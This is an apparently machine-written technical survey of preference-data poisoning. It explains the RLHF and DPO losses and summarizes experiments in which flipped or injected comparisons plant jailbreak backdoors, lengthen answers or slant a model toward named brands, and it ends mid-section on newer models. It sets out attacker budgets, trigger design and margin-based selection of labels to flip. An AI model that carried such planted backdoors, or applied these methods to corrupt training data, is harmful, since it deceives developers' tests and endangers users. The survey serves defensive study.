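# Poisoned human preference data and robust preference optimization for language models

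## How comparisons train a model, and where false ones enter

Preference data consists of human judgements called *comparisons*. Each comparison contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Developers use many thousands of comparisons to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers usefully and declines to help with crimes. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and it is now one of several stages in post-training, the work that follows a model's first training on raw text. The labels often come from people the developer has never met, so someone who wants the finished model to misbehave can supply false ones, an attack called preference poisoning.

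### Collecting the comparisons

Companies usually buy the comparisons they need. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026, describes the process. A vendor supplies the annotators, buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches. A small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. Annotators often grade their preference on a scale of five or eight points, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. Companies also collect preference data from the public, through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side answers in chat applications. Language models now produce many of the labels too. The leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and the mix of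 human and model labels they use is unknown. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released its full human preference data along with the collection methods, so outsiders can inspect little of it.

Several poisoning experiments therefore reuse one public dataset, the *harmless-base* part of the preference data that the AI company Anthropic collected in 2022. As Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and tried to provoke it into saying something harmful. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the *more harmful* one, and the conversation continued from there. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that training reverses the label, so the model that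 learns from these choices gives the more harmful answer the lower score. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, count 42,537 comparisons in harmless-base, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means about 212 of them and a rate of 5% about 2,127.

Anthropic's way of gathering this data would have helped an attacker, because the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, note that giving the two jobs to different people would add robustness. Bai and colleagues spot-checked annotators' writing rather than filtering annotators by the quality of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If harmless-base follows the same pattern as the whole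 collection, each of these workers contributed about 1,700 comparisons to it on average.

### From labels to scores

Most training on comparisons rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

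The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a *reward model* to estimate them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y⁺ for the answer that the label marks as preferred and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

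reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

averaged over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. The formula describes people tolerably well. When Bai and colleagues checked margins against actual choices, the probabilities fitted closely for a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, and a model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly underconfident.

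In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next tunes the language model so that its own answers score well. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy from before preference training. The tuning looks for the π that maximizes the average, over prompts and over answers drawn from π, of

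r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model, and the parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model could drift into odd text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. The usual training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. No human looks at these new answers, so a false label affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

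Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. For any scoring function r, the best π under the penalized objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields direct preference optimization (DPO):

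DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ).

As before, x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets how strongly π is tied to π₀. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, so a false label affects the language model directly. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ for the same difference in score between the two answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, was more effective at lower values of β.

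### One flipped label

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. One answer refuses and the other gives instructions. The label marks the refusal as preferred, and training has already reached a margin of 2, so the loss on this comparison is −log σ(2) = 0.127. If somebody then swaps the label, the answers and their scores stay the same, but the margin becomes −2 and the loss rises to −log σ(−2) = 2.127.

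The slope of the loss determines how each comparison changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues give this slope for DPO, and the reward-model loss behaves the same way. Each comparison's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, is weighted by σ(−margin), which is 0.12 for the true label and 0.88 for the flipped one. DPO also multiplies this weight by β.

So the false comparison gets about seven times the weight of the true one. The loss is designed to give more weight to comparisons where the model disagrees with the label, because the model has little left to learn from those it already ranks as labeled. But the formula treats a false label the same way as a genuine correction. At the start of training, when margins are near zero, true and false labels both have a weight of about 0.5. False labels gain their advantage as the model gets better at predicting the true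 ones, though the weight never exceeds 1, however absurd the label.

The effect of a false label depends on the correct labels that oppose it. If one label in ten is false among otherwise identical comparisons, training settles at a margin of about 2.2, where the weak pulls of the nine correct labels balance the strong pull of the false one. The refusal still scores higher, but by less than it should.

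A model can also learn a margin between two answers without becoming likely to write the preferred one. Under DPO, the margin grows whenever the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both remain unlikely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with 10% of Anthropic's comparisons poisoned learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but the attack's success rate reached only 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Readers of a poisoning result therefore need to know whether the experimenters measured the margin or the attack's success rate.

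### What an attacker can change, and to what end

An attacker's power depends on where in the collection they sit.

| Position | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who ranks ready-made pairs | Fixed | Fixed | Attacker's choice |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Attacker's choice | Written by the model | Attacker's choice |
| Supplier of whole comparisons | Attacker's choice | Attacker's choice | Attacker's choice |
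| User who rates a deployed model | Attacker's choice | Written by the model, steered by the prompt | Attacker's choice |

An annotator who is given ready-made pairs can only make *label flips*. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies this case, in which the attacker cannot add to a fixed dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider it the more realistic case, since many annotators have no say over the prompts. Annotators who do have a say can plant a *trigger*, a word or phrase that later activates a hidden behaviour. Rando and Tramèr assumed such an annotator when they planted the first universal jailbreak backdoor through preference data. Even this attacker has to choose between the two answers the model produces.

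Someone who contributes to a public dataset or tampers with a vendor's files can write every part of an *injected comparison*. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this attacker's problem as finding the smallest set of comparisons that, added to the honest data, brings the trained model within a chosen distance of the behaviour the attacker wants. The size of that set is the *poison budget*. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the training environment fully and can always find an answer pair with exactly the features required. Most real attackers will have less knowledge and fewer suitable answer pairs, so a budget calculated this way tends to underestimate how many comparisons they would need.

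*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user of a deployed model can poison its preference data with only a text box and a thumbs-up button. The attacker phrases a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears, so the company's own model writes the false text. To find the upper limit of such attacks, the researchers also put false ratings directly into the training data of Zephyr-7B, an open model, at a rate of 10% in a set of 2,000. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and produced it in 93% of open-ended ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. This upper limit assumes direct access to the data, which an ordinary user lacks.

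Attackers' aims vary too. One aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In a *universal jailbreak backdoor*, the trigger is a phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests on any subject, and anyone who knows the phrase can use it. The attacker also wants the model to stay safe on ordinary prompts so that ordinary tests find nothing.

An attacker might instead want a general decline in safety, so that the model refuses less often for everyone, without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried both aims on models of seven billion parameters and found the backdoor much easier to achieve. A fixed phrase is a simple pattern to learn, whereas a general decline has to overcome all the honest labels on similar prompts. A general decline is also easier to notice, because any safety test might reveal it.

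An attacker may also want a model to favour a brand, a view or a convenient falsehood. Hillel and colleagues planted invented facts, fake financial news and a habit of writing insecure code. The evidence for brand preferences comes from another stage of training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the worked examples that two 2025 models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to imitate. This taught the models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. During later reinforcement learning, the tool's replies instilled brand preferences that persisted even when the finished model did not call the tool. The experiment does not show whether poisoned comparisons alone would produce such a bias.

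### Poison and ordinary error

Honest annotators get plenty of labels wrong. Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 comparisons and found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50% (they suspected that the sample was a poor one). Some questions are hard, experts are scarce, and annotators differ systematically, for example in how much they favour longer answers. *Random label noise* means errors of this kind, which no attacker planned. They can lean in one direction, but nobody chose that direction to produce a particular behaviour.

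Errors scattered evenly across the labels weaken the learned preference without reversing it. Suppose 90% of people prefer the safe answer for some prompt, and a careless process then flips a fifth of all labels. The recorded preference drops to 74% and the fitted margin falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the safe answer still scores higher.

An attacker places errors where no correct labels will cancel them. If 212 flipped labels are scattered at random in harmless-base, they alter 0.5% of the labels and are hard to tell from honest disagreements. If they are all attached to a phrase that no honest annotator ever typed, they make up every comparison containing that phrase. The poisoning rate is still 0.5% across the dataset, but it is 100% among the only comparisons that teach the model what the phrase means. A training method that tolerates 20% random errors may therefore fail against a fortieth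 as many deliberate ones, so it is a mistake for a developer to treat the 20% as a safety margin.

### The order of a defender's decisions

A team that cannot vouch for its comparisons first chooses a training method, which determines whether a false label reaches the language model directly or through a reward model. For that method, the team can estimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need and compare it with what one annotator, or one person with many accounts, could supply. It uses that estimate to decide who writes prompts, who ranks answers, how many people label the same pair, and how much each person may contribute. It then screens the collected comparisons for poisoned ones.

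Some false comparisons will get through. The team can choose a loss that reduces the influence of suspect labels, although most such corrections assume random errors. It can also train several reward models on separate parts of the data and combine their scores, so that a small batch of poisoned data affects only a few of them. Finally, the team has to decide how to test the finished model. The tests must search deliberately for planted behaviour, because a well-made backdoor does not change ordinary test scores.

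## How a planted trigger passes through a reward model and reinforcement learning

In RLHF, a false label can affect users only after two rounds of training. The reward model must first learn to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present. The language model must then learn from those scores to write such answers. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr followed a backdoor through both rounds, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor needed very little poisoned data to survive the first round and about ten times as much to survive the second. Later experiments with other goals and other kinds of reward help explain this gap and show that it is not a general property of reinforcement learning.

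### The attacker's position

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a malicious annotator plants a universal jailbreak backdoor by adding the trigger to the end of each harmful request and marking the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker does nothing more after submitting these comparisons.

Two assumptions make the attack easier: the developer reuses the same prompts for PPO, so the trigger appears again at that stage, and nobody checks the labels. Both fit the way Anthropic built its 2022 dataset. Searching for harmful prompts would not expose the attacker, because honest annotators were writing them too.

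Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by picking random conversations from harmless-base, adding the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapping the labels. The answers therefore came from Anthropic's models, not from Llama 2, and a real attacker could have tailored the prompts to the model being trained. Before the two rounds of RLHF, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr report that the attack also works when this stage uses clean data.

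### What the reward model learned

The table gives the reward models' accuracy, meaning the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which the safer answer got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
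| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The poisoning has no visible effect on ordinary prompts. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out, unpoisoned comparisons would see the same accuracy at a poisoning rate of 10% as at zero.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) is enough to push the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts below 50%. A reward model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly would score 27% if the trigger reversed every ranking, and the 7B model comes within about a point of that at a 5% poisoning rate. Poisoning more of the data lowers accuracy almost no further. At 0.5%, the trigger reverses only some of the rankings, and the model still ranks many safe answers first.

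Accuracy measures only which answer the reward model scored higher, so Rando and Tramèr also compared how far apart the two scores were, with and without the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs with the widest margins on ordinary prompts became the ones reversed by the widest margins on triggered prompts. The model had learned to reverse its scoring of harm when the trigger was present, so the trigger also affected prompts that the attacker never wrote.

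The wording of the trigger hardly mattered. Six alternatives, including a single character, a row of question marks and a meaningless string, gave similar results. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations did not reliably strengthen the attack. Compared with random selection, it was weaker at a 0.5% poisoning rate, where accuracy on triggered prompts was 49.1%, and stronger at 3%, where accuracy fell to 29.0%.

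### Why the language model resisted until 5%

Next, Rando and Tramèr tuned the 7B and 13B language models with PPO, using the poisoned 7B reward models. For each of 224 test prompts, they collected one answer with the trigger in the prompt and one without, then scored both with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it could not affect the scores. In both model sizes, the backdoor did not appear when 4% of the comparisons were poisoned, but it appeared at 5% (about 2,127 comparisons) and grew stronger at 10%. Average scores on ordinary prompts remained steady throughout.

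Therefore, 212 comparisons could corrupt the reward model but did not corrupt the language model trained with it. The attacker acts through labels, which PPO does not use, so the attacker cannot further influence the new answers or their scores during PPO.

The language model also has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it for one. Suppose it does so for one in a hundred triggered prompts, and PPO makes a single pass through the prompts, sampling one answer for each. Then 212 triggered prompts would produce about two harmful answers to reinforce, and 2,127 would produce about 21.

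When a harmful answer does appear, its lead in score has to outweigh the penalty for leaving the reference model. Under the optimal π, the odds of a harmful answer against a safe one equal the odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(lead / β). If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, a lead of 0.2 raises that share to only 7%, but a lead of 0.5 raises it to 60% and a lead of 1 to more than 99%. So a reward model can rank the harmful answer first in every pair and still hardly change the language model if its leads are small. PPO doesn't fully reach the optimal π, but the formula is steep enough to make a sudden threshold plausible. Extra poison helps the attacker by widening the reward model's leads and putting more triggered prompts into PPO.

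Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already copes with noisy labels, since honest annotators often disagree. But their reward models learned from the same noisy labels and were corrupted when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, so the resistance must come mainly from the reinforcement learning stage, which DPO lacks.

Further runs varied one condition at a time:

- **Longer training.** Two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate produced a working backdoor, though a weaker one than a single pass at 5%. The two passes showed the model more triggered prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,127), so the number of exposures cannot be the whole story.
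- **A single topic.** An attacker who poisoned only conversations about murder, choosing the most harmful of them, succeeded at 3%. The trigger worked well on that topic and had little effect on others.
- **A second objective.** Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference at 3%.
- **Supervised fine-tuning alone.** Models that only imitated the poisoned answers, at rates of 5% and 10%, did not respond to the trigger on new prompts.

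The last result complicates any claim that reinforcement learning is a safeguard, because in this experiment PPO made the backdoor harder to plant but also made it universal.

The 5% threshold comes from experiments with rather poor assistants. In the published samples, an unpoisoned model answered a question about running someone over with "Sorry, what?", and models trained on 10% poisoned data answered ordinary harmful prompts with only dots. A harmlessness score does not penalize such replies much. Rando and Tramèr describe their pipeline as brittle, and the threshold might not be 5% for a better one.

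### Longer answers instead of harmful ones

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an annotator who cannot write prompts and can only flip labels, and who wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more to produce and buy. Its method, RankPoison, searches the dataset for flips that reward length while disturbing the safety ranking as little as possible. It assumes that the attacker can read every comparison before choosing which labels to flip, which few annotators could do.

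To test RankPoison, researchers used it to flip 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons, then trained LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, with PPO. The unpoisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs. This rose to 50.2% with RankPoison and to 46.1% when the same number of labels were flipped at random among pairs whose rejected answer was longer. The final language model's answers averaged 63 tokens (word fragments) without poisoning, 86 with RankPoison and 74 with random flips.

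A shift of less than nine points in the reward model made the answers over a third longer. Unlike the jailbreak, this attack did not weaken in the second round. This is probably because answers vary in length anyway, so PPO always finds some longer ones to reward, whereas a model trained to refuse may hardly ever write a harmful answer. The attack still failed at 1% poisoning and needed at least 3%, and extra passes of PPO strengthened it.

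The attack had side effects. An outside classifier judged 7.4% of the unpoisoned model's answers harmful, compared with 9.9% with RankPoison and 13.7% with random flips. Careful selection made the attack somewhat harder to detect than random flipping, but a developer with a clean model for comparison could still have seen a difference.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues made an everyday word the trigger by flipping only comparisons whose prompt contained "How". The reward model learned this condition precisely. The share of pairs in which it scored the longer answer higher rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on "How" questions, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% on other questions. The language model's answers, however, became 24% longer on "How" questions and 14% longer on the rest. A backdoor that appears confined to triggered prompts in the reward model can thus affect the finished model's answers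 to other prompts too, which gives a tester a chance to notice it without knowing the trigger.

The degree of corruption in the reward model was also a poor predictor of how the language model behaved after training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two or three passes. The one-pass model favoured length most strongly, yet the language model trained with it wrote the shortest answers after PPO. Measuring a poisoned reward model on stored pairs does not show how it will score the answers a language model later writes.

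### Promoting or disparaging a named entity

In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds whole comparisons to a public dataset to make a model mention a chosen company, movement or group favourably or unfavourably. The attack uses no trigger. The researchers tried six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with both slants and on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

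The researchers used a language model to rewrite existing preferred answers so that they mentioned the name with the desired slant. They then added comparisons in which one of these planted answers beat an ordinary rejected answer, a planted answer beat a version with the opposite slant, or the ordinary rejected answer beat the opposite-slant version. They added 2,000 comparisons to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, a rate of 4.6%, and 3,500 to a larger collection drawn from Reddit votes, a rate of 1%. They also used the planted answers in supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 2.3% and 5.1% of the examples, respectively.

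The 3-billion-parameter reward models learned the poisoned preferences easily. On Anthropic's data, they scored the planted answer above the original preferred one in 95% of favourable cases and 80% of unfavourable ones, compared with 31% and 14% for a clean reward model. Their accuracy on unpoisoned pairs stayed at 72%.

For the second round, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced PPO with a simpler procedure called Best-of-N. The 11-billion-parameter language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model learns to imitate the chosen answers. They ran this cycle three times. The table covers five of the 24 attacks. Its third column shows how often the reward model scored the planted answer above the original preferred one, and the remaining columns show how often the language model mentioned the name with the slant the attacker wanted.

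| Name and slant | Dataset | Reward model | After supervised tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, favourable | Anthropic | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Planned Parenthood, unfavourable | Anthropic | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Pfizer, unfavourable | Anthropic | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Shell, favourable | Reddit | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
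| Coca-Cola, favourable | Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it showed a rising trend that ended at 10% or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, and in those 18 reinforcement learning amplified the poison. Every attack succeeded when the model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised tuning. Below that level, results varied, as the Planned Parenthood and Pfizer rows show.

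A strongly poisoned reward model did not guarantee a successful attack. On the Reddit data, the Coca-Cola reward model favoured the planted answers more consistently than the Shell one did, but the Coca-Cola attack stalled at 6% while the Shell attack passed 90%. The Shell attack started with a language model that already praised the company in nearly a third of its answers. Unfavourable attacks were generally harder and accounted for five of the six failures.

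This attack could succeed at a poisoning rate of 1%, whereas Rando and Tramèr's needed 5%, but the two attacks had different tasks. Getting a model to praise a soft drink does not require overcoming a trained refusal, and 32 attempts at each prompt make a rare answer much easier to find. An answer that a model gives 3% of the time will appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 62% of the time. The most successful attacks were also easy to detect, since a developer would quickly notice a model that mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer. As a defence, Baumgärtner and colleagues propose drawing the data for supervised tuning and for the reward model from different sources.

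### Whether reinforcement learning protects the model

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned annotation. Much of today's reinforcement learning, however, uses no annotation. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether its code passes the tests. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this design essentially robust to preference poisoning because there are no preference labels to corrupt.

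Attackers can still poison the training prompts when a checking program replaces human comparisons. Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a universal jailbreak backdoor this way in *Backdoors in RLVR* (ACL, July 2026), without changing the checking program. Each poisoned prompt combines a checkable problem with a harmful request, and its instructions make the model lose the reward for the problem if it refuses the request. The program checks only the solution, not the harmful text beside it, so complying brings a higher reward than refusing.

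The attack used 200 poisoned prompts. Guo and colleagues put the poisoning rate at under 2%, though it is nearer 2.4% for their smallest training set, which had 8,000 mathematics problems. They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. With the trigger present, the attack success rate rose from 9–25% before training to 61–76% after it. Training on clean data alone left the success rate almost unchanged, and the poison had little effect on problem-solving or on safety without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, a looser standard than Rando and Tramèr's single answer per prompt.

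The design removes both of the obstacles that protected Llama 2. The reward comes from an uncorrupted checker, so the attacker has no reward model to corrupt. The model also gets many chances to produce a harmful answer, with eight attempts at each prompt in each of five passes, or 8,000 attempts across the 200 poisoned prompts. The researchers kept only prompts for which other open models sometimes produced both a correct solution and a harmful answer. Without that filter, the attack's success rate on one set of harmful requests dropped from 59% to 9%. This is good evidence that the attack is held back when the model rarely produces harmful answers to reward, and that an attacker who prepares for this obstacle can overcome it.

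Guo and colleagues also compared ways of planting a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning needed about 50 poisoned examples to match reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards using 200. RLHF, which they attacked using Rando and Tramèr's method, had the lowest success rates. The models were trained on poisoned data alone, so these rates are a poor guide to those in a realistic mixture of clean and poisoned data, but the order of the methods agrees with the 2023 result.

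The comparison also supports the earlier finding about generalization. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 200 poisoned examples, the supervised backdoor worked more often than the one planted through verifiable rewards on requests like those in training (79% against 69%). On unfamiliar tasks, such as writing malicious code, the supervised backdoor worked in 39% of cases and the other in 82%. Models seem to generalize a behaviour better when they find it through reward than when they copy it from examples.

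The attack's practical weakness is that its trigger, a long set of instructions, is much easier to spot in a training set than a single odd word. Because the attack involves no comparisons, it does not lower Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold for false human labels. But it shows that reinforcement learning does not inherently screen out small amounts of poison.

Clean reinforcement learning also does not reliably remove a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned 5% of an agent's supervised training data and then ran GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The agent got better at the tasks and kept the backdoor. Lai and colleagues planted a habit of calling an attacker's tool, and clean reinforcement learning strengthened it because the tool supplied correct answers, which earned reward. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 called the tool in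 at most 0.2% of cases. Afterwards, the rate on training prompts was between 40% and 98%, depending on the model and the version of the attack.

The timing in one of those runs fits the explanation that a behaviour must appear before reward can strengthen it. Qwen3-8B made no recorded calls to the tool for the first 144 training steps, then its call rate climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure from a checkpoint with only 2% poison in its supervised data, the backdoor did not emerge in the full 600 steps. A team that tests a model only before reinforcement learning could therefore find nothing and still release a model with a working backdoor.

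## Choosing between a reward model and direct preference optimization

Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of the comparisons before their backdoor survived PPO, and most of that resistance came from the reinforcement learning stage. DPO has no such stage, so false labels should do more damage. Experiments with jailbreak backdoors mostly support this, though the size of the difference depends on how much of the dataset the attacker can see. The main theoretical comparison of the two methods reaches the opposite conclusion.

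### Random poison and selected poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned harmless-base with Rando and Tramèr's attack, then used DPO with β = 0.1 to train 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma on it. They tested each model on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it complies fully). A clean reward model also scored answers with and without the trigger, and the gap between the two scores measures how much harm the trigger adds.

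Some runs poisoned randomly chosen comparisons. Others poisoned the comparisons with the widest margins under a model trained with DPO on the clean dataset. That model is most confident about these comparisons, so swapping their labels creates the largest errors.

The table gives the results after five passes through the data. In each cell, the first number is for random poison and the second for selected poison.

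| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, score gap | Mistral, score gap | Gemma, score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

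Random poisoning had little effect on DPO at rates of 1% or below, except in Gemma, but clearly worked at 4%. PPO became vulnerable at close to the same rate. Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared the two methods with 10% of the data poisoned. DPO got two training passes, while PPO got one for the reward model and one for the language model. The resulting models were about equally poisoned.

Selected poison had a visible effect at 0.5%, or about 212 comparisons, and Pathmanathan and colleagues treat this as the rate at which DPO becomes vulnerable. GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 support them, since 0.5% of selected poison scored the same as 4% of random poison. The clean reward model's scores give weaker support, because 0.5% of selected poison did only about half as much damage as 4% of random poison in Mistral and Gemma. At 1%, selected poison roughly matched or beat 4% of random poison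 in all three models. This suggests that selection cuts the amount of poison needed to about a quarter.

The number of training passes also matters, and stopping early protects some models but not others. With 0.5% selected poison, Llama 2's GPT-4 rating was 2.09 after two passes, barely above the 1.99 for random poison, and reached 3.42 only after five. Gemma's score gap was already 2.65 after two passes.

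The effect of β, which Pathmanathan and colleagues measured on Llama 2 at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%, follows from the DPO loss. To reach a margin of 2 at β = 0.1, the model must raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's to about 485 million times its value under the reference model. At β = 0.5, a factor of 55 is enough. A high β limits how far a false label can move the model, but also how far an honest one can.

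Attacks without a trigger were far harder. To make Mistral less safe in general, an attacker had to poison 25% of the dataset, over 10,000 comparisons, even when selecting which comparisons to poison. This did about as much damage as poisoning a random 50%. Few attackers could supply so much poisoned data, so the choice between the two methods should depend on how well they resist backdoors.

### The access that selection requires

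To rank the comparisons, an attacker needs the whole dataset, the developer's starting model, and enough computing power to train that model once. The attacker must also be able to change any comparison, including its prompt. Someone who republishes a doctored copy of a public dataset has all of this, and a vendor employee who handles the files might too.

An ordinary annotator has far fewer comparisons to choose from, because annotators see only their own share of the work and cannot rank what others have yet to write. One of the busiest annotators behind harmless-base, with about 1,700 comparisons, could still pick the best 212 to poison. Those would be the top eighth of a small sample, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker takes the top 0.5% of the whole dataset.

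An attacker who does not know the starting model could rank the comparisons using a different model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top-ranked 0.5%, about 47 of 212 comparisons, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two different selections could both work, but the low overlap suggests that a developer gains something by not announcing which model it will train.

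The attacker does not need sophisticated methods. Ranking comparisons by margin worked better than ranking them by gradients, which worked better than random choice. Spreading the selected poison evenly across topics did not help. Most of the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried also failed to catch the selected comparisons.

It is less clear whether choosing which examples to poison would help an attacker against PPO. Rando and Tramèr gained little from choosing the most harmful conversations, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of training make careful selection less effective. However, they leave the search for an equivalent ranking against PPO to future work. In the RankPoison attack, which made models write longer answers, the flipped labels were selected, and after PPO they lengthened answers nearly twice as much as random flips did. PPO may therefore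 seem resistant to selected poison partly because researchers have made few attempts to use it.

### Newer models

With models from 2024 and 2025, DPO is the weaker method even when the attacker chooses at random which labels to flip. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports experiments on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first taught each model to refuse harmful requests by training it on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which were refusals. They then trained it on harmless-base with some labels flipped, and judged its answers by reading them.

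When only the comparisons were poisoned, DPO on the smallest Qwen3 model produced a backdoor that worked on 92.8% of triggered prompts at a 1.5% poisoning rate, and on all of them at 2%. With PPO, the backdoor almost never worked, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

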